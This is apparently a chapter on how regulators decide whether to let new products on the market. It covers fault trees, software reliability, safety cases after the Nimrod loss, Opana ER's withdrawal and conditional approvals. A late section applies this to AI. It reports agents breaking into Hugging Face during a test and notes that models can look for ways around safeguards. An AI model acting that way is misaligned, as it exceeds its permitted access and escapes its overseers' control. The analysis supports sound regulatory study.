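American law does not require a company to run any particular test before it notifies the EPA of a new industrial chemical, so the agency often knows little about the chemical beyond its molecular structure. Its chemists look for tested chemicals with a similar structure and assume that the new one will behave like them. This works well for some harms. Among many simple organic chemicals, toxicity to fish increases steadily with solubility in fat, so a line fitted to the results for tested chemicals gives a usable estimate for an untested one.

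A small change in a molecule can make it much more or less toxic. The solvents hexane and heptane differ by only one carbon and two hydrogen atoms. The body turns hexane into a compound that damages nerves, and shoe factory workers who breathed hexane lost the feeling in their hands and feet. The body makes very little of the corresponding compound from heptane, which does far less damage. Massengill's chemist could have pointed out that glycerin, a sweet liquid chemically related to diethylene glycol, was a common and harmless ingredient of medicines. A comparison is therefore much stronger when chemists know why the older chemical is harmful or harmless and can check that the same explanation applies to the new one.

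Some medical devices only have to be "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, so small increases in risk can add up over successive models. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, too small an increase to notice, the tenth successor is about 2.6 times as risky as the original. In 2005 the FDA cleared an all-metal artificial hip from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, without a clinical trial because it was similar to earlier hips. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about one patient in eight had needed a replacement within five years.

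### Fault trees and shared causes

A new airliner or reactor may have no older design close enough to compare and too few accidents to count, so engineers calculate the risk. A fault tree starts with the disaster, such as the loss of all steering, and works backward to the failures that could cause it. Analysts add the probabilities of rare failures when any one of them would be enough to cause the disaster, and multiply the probabilities when several failures have to happen together.

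Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, either of which can fly it alone, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or one in ten billion, which is a tenth of the one-in-a-billion ceiling for catastrophic failures. Now suppose that 1% of failures disable both channels at once, because of a lightning strike, a flaw in shared software, or a mechanic who repeats a mistake. The chance of losing both rises to 1% of one in 100,000, or one in ten million, which is 1,000 times the first answer and 100 times the ceiling. A third channel would hardly help if the same cause disabled it too.

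Hidden failures can make the calculation just as wrong. The figure of one in ten billion holds only if someone notices and repairs a dead channel within the hour. If mechanics check the channels only every 1,000 hours, each has about a 1% chance of failing between checks, and the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. Averaged over the 1,000 hours, that is again one in ten million per hour.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several protections at once. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems so that it could lose two and still steer. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the debris disabled all three. The pilots managed a crash landing in Iowa by varying the power of the two remaining engines, but 112 of the 296 people on board died.

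Designers can make physical parts fairly independent by giving them separate boxes, power supplies and shielding. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argue that this does not work for software, because its faults come from human reasoning and different programmers can misunderstand the same difficult case. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

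Testing may never reveal that the versions' failures are connected. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently and estimate a failure rate for the system hundreds of times lower than the real one.

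### Failures too rare for testing

Testing the whole system would avoid such assumptions, but it can take too long to help the official who must decide whether to certify the design. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. One copy would have to run for about 342,000 years, or 1,000 copies for 342 years each. A fleet of 5,000 airliners flying a combined 15 million hours a year would need 200 years.

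Butler and Finelli, of the American space agency NASA, considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the program running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. One shortcut they considered was to plot how quickly a program improves as programmers fix its faults, then extend the curve. In one set of real data, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 to meet the target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

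Running the tests faster than real time helps only in special cases. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 months of testing is enough. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the reliability that anyone can scientifically claim for software "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a leading international standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems while acknowledging that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

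Engineers use probability to predict failures of physical parts, which wear out at rates that tests can measure, and try to exclude design errors by other means. One is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that this is practical only if designers plan the system with proof in mind. Another is strict control of how software is developed. For the most critical aircraft software, regulators expect developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and test every decision the program can make, and they expect independent reviewers to check the results. Airbus also gives its airliners flight computers with different processors and separately written software, so that one error is less likely to disable them all.

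These methods have an excellent record in aviation, but none establishes a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A proof also shows only that software meets its specification. When a sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX gave a false reading, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as its designers had specified. They had assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept reliability requirements modest enough to test or stop expecting experiments to confirm the strict ones. Aviation regulators have in effect kept the strict requirement for the aircraft but no longer ask for a measured failure rate for its software.

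### Safety cases

When the evidence for a product includes trials, calculations, proofs and judgment, someone has to explain how it fits together. A safety case does this with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, car makers and the armed forces have since adopted it, and some AI developers have begun to use it.

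Hawkins, an engineer at the University of York, illustrates the method with a pump that delivers insulin to patients. The main claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", where routine use means use according to the manual and adequately safe means that the maker has reduced every risk as far as reasonably practicable. The maker argues that this is true if it has dealt with each hazard on a list. This divides the main claim into smaller ones, that the risks of too much insulin, too little insulin and infection are each under control. The maker keeps dividing the claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test of the dosing mechanism, to support it directly. A critic can then attack a particular step, such as the assumption that the list of hazards is complete, on which the whole argument depends.

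The loss of Nimrod XV230 shows how badly predictions of harm can fail. On 2 September 2006 the Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a very hot air pipe. The Ministry of Defence and the plane's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for it. According to the official inquiry, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

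Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to the summary reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire risk from the hot pipe. It deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found that these failures rested on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

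That assumption was complacent and statistically unsound. A fleet's record of 300,000 flying hours without such a fire showed only that the rate was probably below one in 100,000 hours. The Nimrod had also changed during the period its record covered, since BAE's predecessor added permanent equipment for refueling in the air in about 1989, 20 years after XV230 entered service.

Leveson, the MIT engineer who had helped run the software experiment, thinks the fault lies partly in the method. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarized them for other engineers in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014). Someone arguing that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. She believes that reviewers are subject to it too.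 *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Leveson also doubts that regulators have enough expertise to judge whatever argument a company chooses to make. One European regulator relied on companies' probability calculations because the designs were too complex to understand. When Leveson asked how he could tell whether the calculations were right, he had no answer. By her count, Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore oil and gas installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She would rather have regulators prescribe precautions that experience has shown to work, as they largely do in civil aviation.

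Andrew Rae, a safety engineer at York, replied in the same discussion that someone still has to decide whether prescribed precautions suit a particular system, and a safety case at least requires the company to explain why. He agreed that companies seldom write safety cases properly, except perhaps in railways, and that this counts against the method. If a car is very safe below 40 miles an hour but everyone drives it at 50, he wrote, at some point one has to stop calling it safe. Both complained that hardly anyone had tested which approach works better. Prescribing precautions depends on past experience, so it is less useful for a product unlike any before it.

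Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls safety cases invaluable when properly used, although too many had become "self-fulfilling prophesies". His inquiry had concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. He wanted safety cases to be shorter, written with help from the people who fly and repair the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody began by assuming safety. Hawkins would have writers stop after each step of the argument to look for reasons it might be wrong, before an independent reviewer sees it. Either reform might have helped with the Nimrod, but the hot pipe was already on the list of hazards, and nobody with the authority to act on it read the file carefully enough to see that the work was unfinished.

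Some researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety case by giving each step a number and combining the numbers. A NASA review, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any of these techniques gives trustworthy results. The techniques' inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of checking the technique against real cases.

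### Known probabilities and deep uncertainty

An insurer with records of millions of similar houses can predict roughly how many will burn down next year, but not which ones. Under deep uncertainty, experts disagree about how a harm would come about, how likely it is, or even which harms are possible. They may still estimate a probability, but new evidence can change it much more. If a drug has made 1,000 of 10,000 patients ill, results from a few more patients will barely change the estimate of 10%. But if 10% is a panel's guess about a kind of accident that has never happened, a single experiment might reasonably move it to 1% or 50%.

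A regulator may have to act when one competent expert puts the probability of harm at 5% and another puts it at 40%. Averaging the two gives 22.5%, which neither expert believes. Many statisticians would say that a careful person can express any uncertainty as a probability. That may be right for someone making their own decision, but it does not settle how a regulator should act when experts disagree.

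A regulator can still ask whether the disagreement matters. The product in the earlier example would bring society $100 million if safe and cost it $300 million if unsafe. A year of testing would establish whether it is safe but reduce the benefit by a tenth. The table shows the expected value of each choice before subtracting the cost of the test.

| Choice | If the chance of danger is 5% | If it is 40% |
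|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $80 million | −$60 million |
| Test for a year, then decide | $85.5 million | $54 million |
| Refuse for good | $0 | $0 |

The experts disagree about whether selling now is better than refusing, but testing first is the best choice on either estimate. Testing first is better than selling now whenever the chance of danger is above about 3%, so the regulator only has to decide whether the chance could reasonably be that low, not which expert is right. It can publish the threshold for others to dispute.

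This works in the example because a test would settle the matter and the possible loss has a known limit. Without the test, the regulator must either allow the sale or refuse it, the experts' figures support opposite decisions, and the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the size of the loss is also unknown, the regulator may still be able to limit it by restricting how many people are exposed at first, unless the harm can spread beyond the first users, as an infection can.

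The TGN1412 trial could have used such a limit. The researchers gave the antibody to the six men about ten minutes apart, before the first had time to show a reaction. The official inquiry later recommended that researchers in trials of this kind give the drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the next. The TGN1412 researchers could have seen the need for this precaution without estimating how likely the drug was to cause harm.

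## Harm that the applicant did not intend

The researchers who ran the TGN1412 trial did not intend to harm the six volunteers, but they still should have taken the precaution. Entry control also depends on the harm a product is predicted to cause, not on its maker's motives. This is harder to justify when some of that harm would come from other people's choices, because the maker still loses its market.

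### Three routes from a product to a harm

A *defect* is a flaw that hurts people who use the product as its maker intended, like the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide or the wear in DePuy's metal hips. *Foreseeable misuse* is use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted. Teenagers' use of sweet e-cigarette liquids, which concerned the FDA, counts as foreseeable misuse because the makers had promised not to sell to teenagers. Harm comes from the *product's own conduct* when the product does something that neither its maker nor its user chose.

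Most ordinary products do nothing until someone uses them, but living things can cause harm through their own conduct. In the late 1960s, scientists in Canada and the United States released a European weevil to eat the seeds of musk thistle, a pasture weed. Tests had shown that the weevil could also breed on thistles from the same group as North America's native species, but the scientists expected it to prefer the weed. By the 1990s it was destroying much of the seed of some native thistles.

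These routes require different predictions and remedies. A maker can often repair a defect. A regulator can reduce misuse by limiting who gets the product, but it must predict how people will respond to the limits. Neither remedy helps much once a weevil has spread.

### The removal of Opana ER

In 2006, the FDA approved Opana ER, a slow-release painkiller containing the opioid oxymorphone. Some people crushed the tablets and snorted them to get the whole dose at once. *Regulatory History of Opana ER* (Fields, 2017), a presentation by FDA staff, describes how the maker, Endo Pharmaceuticals, tried to stop this by adding polyethylene oxide, which makes a tablet hard to crush and turns it into a thick gel in liquid. The FDA approved the new tablet in December 2011 but would not let Endo label it as resistant to abuse, because its studies did not support that claim.

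The new tablet did make snorting less attractive. In one of Endo's trials, 38 recreational opioid users rated how much they liked a snorted dose, on a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 was strong liking. The crushed tablet scored an average of 70 at its peak, compared with 88 for the same dose of pure oxymorphone. But the body absorbs only about 10% of swallowed oxymorphone, so people who could no longer snort the drug had a strong reason to inject it, and FDA chemists found that they could still make an injectable solution from the tablets. An FDA pharmacologist concluded that these facts "might predict a shift" to injection, but he presented this conclusion in March 2017, after the shift had already appeared in the data.

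The FDA had 31 reports of people snorting, injecting or otherwise misusing the original tablet over about five and a half years, and 77 for the new one over about four and a half. The new tablet therefore had roughly three times as many reports a year, and injection had replaced snorting as the main method. The staff warned that such reports are incomplete and cannot be used to calculate a rate of abuse.

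Surveys of people assessed for drug problems at treatment centers had a different weakness, in that the share of interviews from each state could change. In one survey, Tennessee accounted for 2.3% of interviews before the change to the tablet and 12.1% afterward, and 8.5% of the people assessed there had abused the original tablet. This shift would have raised the survey's overall rate of abuse by about 0.8 percentage points even if nobody had changed their behavior.

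The evidence that injecting the new tablet caused a new injury was stronger. The FDA identified 59 reports of a serious disorder in which small blood clots damage organs, all among people who had injected the tablet. Its scientists then injected guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients alone. The injections broke down the animals' red blood cells and damaged their kidneys, mainly because of the polyethylene oxide, which Endo had added to deter abuse.

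At a public meeting that month, Endo argued that snorting had declined and that the jump in injection was an anomaly in Tennessee (Scrip, 2017). Jana McAninch, an FDA epidemiologist, found the evidence of a shift compelling. The outside experts voted 18 to 8 that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks, but disagreed about the remedy. Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS* reports that some wanted the drug off the market and others thought strict limits on prescribing might be enough. Mendelson, a participant, warned that removal would push people toward generic oxymorphone. He said, "We might have to accept intranasal abuse to get rid of IV abuse" (HCPLive, *FDA Advisory Committee Wants Restrictions on Oxymorphone Hydrochloride ER*).

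On 8 June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw the tablet and said it would take steps to revoke the approval if Endo declined. The FDA (2017) said this was the first time it had sought to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug center, said that the new tablet had "dangerous unintended consequences" and that injecting it had led to a serious outbreak of disease.

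The FDA's announcement did not name the outbreak, but the best-known one linked to injected oxymorphone was in rural Indiana. The evidence from there does not fit Woodcock's account well. Conrad, Bradley and colleagues (2015), in *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone*, counted 135 people with HIV in a community of 4,200. The county usually reported fewer than five cases a year. *Opioid and other drug use and drug-related mortality* gives a later total of 181. All 108 patients who reported injecting drugs named oxymorphone as their drug of choice. But Conrad and colleagues say these patients mostly used tablets "not designed to resist crushing or dissolving", a description that does not fit Endo's new version. Generic copies of the original were still on sale, and in 2013 the FDA had rejected a petition from Endo that would have removed them.

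The blood disorder and the change in how people took the drug therefore supported removal better than the HIV outbreak did. Because the generics stayed on the market, the number of injections prevented also depended on how many people switched to them, and the FDA had no good estimate of that.

### Abuse potential before a drug is on sale

The drug statute refers to a drug's safety under the conditions on its label, and no label recommends injecting crushed tablets. The FDA still considers harm from such misuse when it reviews opioids. Under its draft guidance, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019), reviewers consider misuse, addiction and overdose among patients and among people who never had a prescription, such as a patient's children. They also consider whether a tablet designed to deter abuse might lead people who snort the drug to inject it instead. The FDA's guidance page, *Opioid Analgesic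 Drugs* (2026), still listed it as a draft in May 2026. Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned, advised the agency to consider asking Congress for more authority over opioid approvals.

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 deals with misuse more directly. It sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, medical use and risk of dependence. The FDA evaluates the science, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) chooses the schedule. Schedule I bars a drug from ordinary medical use. Drugs in the other schedules stay legal with conditions. For Schedule II drugs such as oxymorphone, these include secure storage, production quotas and a ban on prescription refills.

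The DEA can schedule a new drug as a controlled substance before anyone has bought it. The FDA approved lasmiditan, a migraine drug, in October 2019, but the maker had to wait to sell it until the DEA placed it in Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule, in early 2020. In a trial, recreational drug users had liked lasmiditan more than a placebo but less than the sedative alprazolam. The DEA's decision relied on a prediction that people might misuse the drug, but it delayed sales by only a few months and imposed light conditions.

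### Foreseeable misuse of consumer goods and exports

British law lets producers sell a consumer product only if it is safe under normal or "reasonably foreseeable" conditions of use, with particular attention to children and the elderly. People stand on chairs to reach shelves, so a chair must be safe to stand on. A chair is not unsafe merely because someone could throw it or because a stronger chair exists.

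A regulator can turn a prediction about misuse into a test, as the United States did with cigarette lighters. American toddlers used to start fires with their parents' lighters, even though the lighters worked as designed. Since 1994, federal rules have required disposable lighters to be made so that at least 85% of a test panel of children aged about three and a half to four cannot light them. Adults can still buy lighters, and manufacturers know exactly what they have to prove.

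Export controls depend even more on what other people will do. Dual-use goods have both civilian and military uses. A corrosion-resistant valve, for example, can be used in a dairy or a nerve gas plant, so officials examine the buyer. The United States keeps a list of foreign organizations that need a license for goods that others can buy freely. It can add an organization if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that the organization poses a significant risk to national security. An honest American seller may therefore lose a sale because of the risk the buyer poses.

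In January 2012 British officials licensed the export of sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride to Syria. The buyer said the chemicals were for finishing aluminum. Chemists can also use them to make the nerve agent sarin. The British government revoked the licenses that summer, after new European Union sanctions, and later said that none of the chemicals had left Britain. The exporter had done nothing wrong, but civil war had made the Syrian government much more dangerous.

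### Licenses that depend on character

Some licenses depend on who is applying. British councils may license a taxi driver only if he or she is a "fit and proper person", and British police must decide whether someone is fit to have a gun. The danger in these cases comes mostly from what the license holder will choose to do, so that person's record is some of the best evidence. The maker's character matters much less for a pill made to a fixed formula.

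The applicant's character still matters because the regulator relies on the applicant to provide accurate data and to keep any conditions. In the late 1980s, several American makers of generic drugs bribed FDA reviewers or submitted false test results, and in 1992 Congress gave the agency power to bar such companies and people from the application process. The Atomic Energy Act also lets the NRC ask about a reactor applicant's character, since even a safely designed reactor can be dangerous if its operator skips maintenance.

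Character tests can look like punishment. In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), the Supreme Court considered a doctor who had gone to prison for performing an abortion. New York later barred anyone with a felony conviction from practicing medicine. The majority held that the state could require good character in doctors and treat a conviction as proof that a doctor lacked it. Three justices considered the ban a second punishment for the same crime. Their objection had merit, because the law applied no matter how long ago the crime was and gave Hawker no chance to show that he had changed.

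### Guilt without intent

American food and drug law goes further and holds some people criminally liable for harm they neither intended nor knew about. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a small Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were adulterated or mislabeled. The jury convicted him, though it could not agree whether to convict his company.

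The Court upheld the conviction five to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the statute put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Congress, he explained, had preferred to place the hardship on people who could find out about the danger rather than on an "innocent public who are wholly helpless". Justice Murphy replied for the dissenters that "guilt is personal" and that nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew about the shipments.

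John Park's responsibility was more remote. He was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. The FDA had already written to him about similar conditions in Philadelphia. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction and his fine of $50 on each of five counts. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew he was doing wrong, but he could raise the defense that he had been "powerless" to prevent the violation, since the law does not require what is "objectively impossible". Justice Stewart, dissenting, agreed that carelessness was enough for guilt but thought the trial judge had not told the jury to look for it.

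Frankfurter's argument supports refusing a product better than it supports convicting a person. A seller can usually discover a danger more easily than the public can. This is a good reason to make the seller bear the cost of preventing it, but a much weaker reason to convict the seller of a crime.

### Why refusal is not punishment

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment both imposes a hardship and condemns the person who suffers it. A refusal based on predicted harm imposes a hardship without condemning the applicant. One way to tell if a refusal is punitive is to ask whether the regulator would give any other applicant the same answer on the same product and evidence, and would change its answer if the product or the evidence changed. If the regulator refuses a product from a company with a bad reputation but would approve it from a popular one, and the company's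 record has no bearing on the risk, the refusal is punitive even if the regulator describes it differently.

Opana ER led to both a judgment of blame and a request to remove the drug from the market. In 2024 an Endo subsidiary pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over its salespeople's claims to doctors in 2012 and 2013 that the new tablet deterred abuse, and a court ordered it to pay about $1.5 billion in fines and forfeiture. The 2017 request to remove the drug did not depend on that judgment and would have been just as justified if every salesperson had told the truth.

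A blameless company still loses money when a regulator refuses its product. Endo sold $158.9 million worth of Opana ER in the year before the FDA asked it to withdraw the drug (Brennan 2017, *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*). Patients who took the tablets as directed had to find another treatment. The state imposed these losses mainly because of what other people did with the drug.

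The Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner examine this kind of coercion in *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but they worry that governments label measures preventive to avoid the safeguards of a criminal trial. They would therefore require preventive measures to be necessary, proportionate, no more restrictive than needed, and open to independent challenge. Most of their examples concern people, such as detainees whom officials consider dangerous. Locking someone up on a forecast overrides their claim to be presumed harmless and treats them as unable to choose otherwise. These objections don't apply to a tablet, so the state can restrict products on much weaker evidence. The maker and the users still deserve the safeguards, because they lose out when a product is restricted.

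In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to have others impose risks on them, although other considerations can override it. Imposing a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but nearly all of them benefit from being able to drive. On this view, a company that wants to sell a dangerous product has to justify the risk to the people who bear it, and a regulator that refuses the product does not take away a right the company already had. The risk from a strong painkiller is hard to justify to the partner of someone who caught HIV from a shared needle, unless the partner also gains from living in a society where such painkillers are available.

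Hansson's principle supports entry control but does not determine how strict the rules should be. People disagree about which systems are fair, and refusing a product leaves some patients in pain.

### Other people's choices

A regulator deciding whether to refuse a product needs to know whether there will be fewer injuries without it, so predictable crimes count as much as predictable accidents. The most natural objection is that the wrongdoer causes the harm, not the maker. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), found that both lawyers and ordinary people usually trace a harm back to the last free and deliberate act, and no further. If a customer stabs someone, few people would say the knife maker caused the injury. That is a good rule for assigning blame, but a regulator can refuse a product without blaming its maker. The objection is stronger when competent adults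 endanger only themselves, because the regulator is then overriding their choice for their own good. Toddlers who play with lighters have not made such a choice, and an addicted person's choice is at most partly free.

Honest users can also complain that they lose out because of what others did. They are not punished, but their loss may still be unfair or too large. Suppose a painkiller gives patients relief worth $30 million a year more than the next best drug does, while people who inject it suffer $40 million a year in harm. If they all stop injecting, refusal leaves society $10 million a year better off. If half switch to another opioid and suffer just as much, refusal prevents only $20 million of harm and leaves society $10 million a year worse off. The relevant figure is the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a product adds to what would exist without it.

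Suppose that limiting the drug to specialist clinics would cost patients $5 million and cut injection by 60%. If no one switched, this limit would gain $19 million, almost twice as much as refusal. If half of the former injectors switched, it would still gain $7 million. A regulator that has to look for the least restrictive effective measure would find this option, but one that asks only whether the drug causes more harm than good would miss it. The experts who favored strict limits on Opana ER made this kind of argument, though nobody had reliable figures for it.

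The objection that this reasoning has no natural limit is harder to answer. Criminals use knives, cars, fertilizer and telephones, and a regulator could foresee all of these uses. Considering marginal risk helps here too, since banning one brand of kitchen knife would prevent almost no stabbings. Requiring evidence of actual misuse, or of misuse in a closely parallel case, also helps, because almost any misuse is conceivable. But these considerations only make some refusals more reasonable than others. A legislature has to decide where the limit is, and should write it down before applications arrive.

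The maker also needs a chance to dispute the forecast, since a lack of intent to harm does not rebut it. Before withdrawing a drug's approval, the FDA must normally offer the company a hearing. Endo gave up its chance at a hearing when it agreed to remove Opana ER from the market. Patients who took the drug had no equivalent right, although members of the public could speak at the experts' meeting.

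### An AI developer's three routes to harm

All three routes apply to the developer of an AI model. A model that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine has a defect. A model that helps a criminal write software for breaking into computers has worked as designed, and the harm comes from misuse. In the case of misuse, the developer resembles an exporter of dual-use goods, because the same skill also helps people defend computers. The regulator would have to estimate how much the model adds to what criminals can already do, and whether limiting access would protect the public while burdening honest users less than a refusal would.

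A model can also cause harm through its own actions. If a user gives it a legitimate task and the freedom to act on a computer network, it may complete the task in a harmful way, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It is hard to call this a defect in training, because engineers usually recognize a defect by comparing a product with its specification, and nobody can write a complete specification for a system that people use for almost anything. There may also be no misuser to deter, trace or prosecute. The objection about other people's choices is therefore much weaker here, and more of the burden falls on the developer and on whoever decides about release.

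The weevil is the closest parallel among older products, because its keepers knew what it could eat and guessed wrong about what it would eat. But a weevil can do damage in only a few ways, while a capable model can write programs, send messages and look for a way around a safeguard, and thousands of copies can do so at once. That combination is new to entry control. It increases the possible harm and makes the objection about limits harder to answer, because a regulator who may refuse a model for anything it might conceivably do could refuse every model.

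## Refusing, attaching conditions and correcting mistakes

A regulator that hesitates to refuse a product can limit who gets it, how they use it, how many people use it at first, or how long the permission lasts. Such conditions work only if people follow them.

### Limits on buyers, uses, numbers and time

Thalidomide went on sale in the United States in 1998 under *restricted distribution*. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to register with a program run by the maker, Celgene. A woman who could become pregnant had to take a pregnancy test before starting the drug and regularly afterward, and generally had to use two forms of contraception. Pharmacists could supply only 28 days' worth at a time, with no automatic refills. The warning label Merrell offered in 1961 would have left these precautions to doctors and patients. Few exposed pregnancies have been reported in the United States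 since 1998. In Brazil, where leprosy is far more common, doctors kept prescribing thalidomide, and a few mothers were still giving birth to babies with the same injuries in the 2000s, sometimes after taking a relative's tablets.

*Binding limits on use* are common for new industrial chemicals. In 2009 DuPont wanted to make GenX, a pair of related chemicals used to produce nonstick coatings. GenX would replace an older chemical that never broke down in the environment. The EPA suspected that GenX would persist too and might be toxic. It signed a consent order, a binding agreement that let DuPont go ahead if it ran further tests and captured 99% of what its plants would otherwise release into air and water. In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that their drinking water contained GenX from a factory upstream. The company said the GenX was a by-product of a different process,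 in use since 1980. The order did not cover by-products. A consent order binds only the company that signs it, so the EPA often follows one with a rule requiring other firms to notify the agency before they depart from the same limits.

California uses *staged entry* for driverless cars. A company needs one permit to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one and a third to offer rides to the public. The state gave Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, its public permit in 2021 but allowed its cars only on certain San Francisco streets, at night and at up to 30 miles an hour. Officials relaxed these limits in August 2023, then had Cruise halve its fleet about a week later, after a collision with a fire engine. On 2 October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.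 The state suspended the permits three weeks later, when Cruise still had only a few hundred cars. It said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, and the company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Staged entry works badly if the regulator learns about accidents only from the company.

*Expiry dates* require the maker to justify its product again. The EU first approves a pesticide ingredient for at most ten years, after which the maker must apply for renewal. EU governments argued for months over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, before renewing it for five years in 2017. The scientific review then ran late, so the European Commission extended the approval for a year, and in 2023 it renewed glyphosate for ten years. With an expiry date, the regulator doesn't have to build a case for withdrawal, but officials usually extend the approval if they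 can't finish the review in time.

### Accelerated approval and withdrawal

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug before it has finished proving that the drug works. The FDA created this route in 1992 in response to the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while trials continued. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes how it works. The drug must treat a serious condition that has few existing treatments. The company needs to show only that the drug improves a surrogate outcome, such as tumor size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. After approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA uses the result to decide whether to grant full approval or withdraw the drug. The agency granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021. Half of these became full approvals, after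 a median of 3.2 years.

The FDA may accept a very small effect on a surrogate. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys cannot make enough of a muscle protein. Key FDA staff thought a drug would probably have to raise the protein to at least 10% of normal to help, but patients on Exondys 51 had less than 1% in the trials. The company missed its deadline for confirming a benefit but still sells the drug. A surrogate can also fail to show harm from the treatment, as with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide. The cancer drug Avastin slowed the growth of breast tumors in its first trial, but later trials showed no gain in survival, partly because the treatment killed some patients.

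A company that is already selling its drug has less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial. Patients also have less reason to join it. The FDA's *Project Confirm* points out that they may not want to risk a placebo when they can get the drug from their doctor. In 2022 a federal watchdog found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had fallen behind schedule. Congress responded that year by letting the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before approval, and by making them report progress every 180 days.

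That is a sensible reform, but small companies may struggle to comply. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster review of another drug, but it would receive the voucher only once its own drug was approved.

Companies have contested only three of the FDA's proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval. Withdrawing approval took 11 months for Avastin's use in breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. Makena failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 but stayed on sale until 2023. The 2022 law also sped up withdrawals, and the next contested one, of the cancer drug Pepaxto, took seven months. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the agency's power over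 a company is greatest just before the product enters the market and drops significantly afterward. The three cases support that conclusion, though most companies withdraw voluntarily when the FDA asks.

### The value of a pilot

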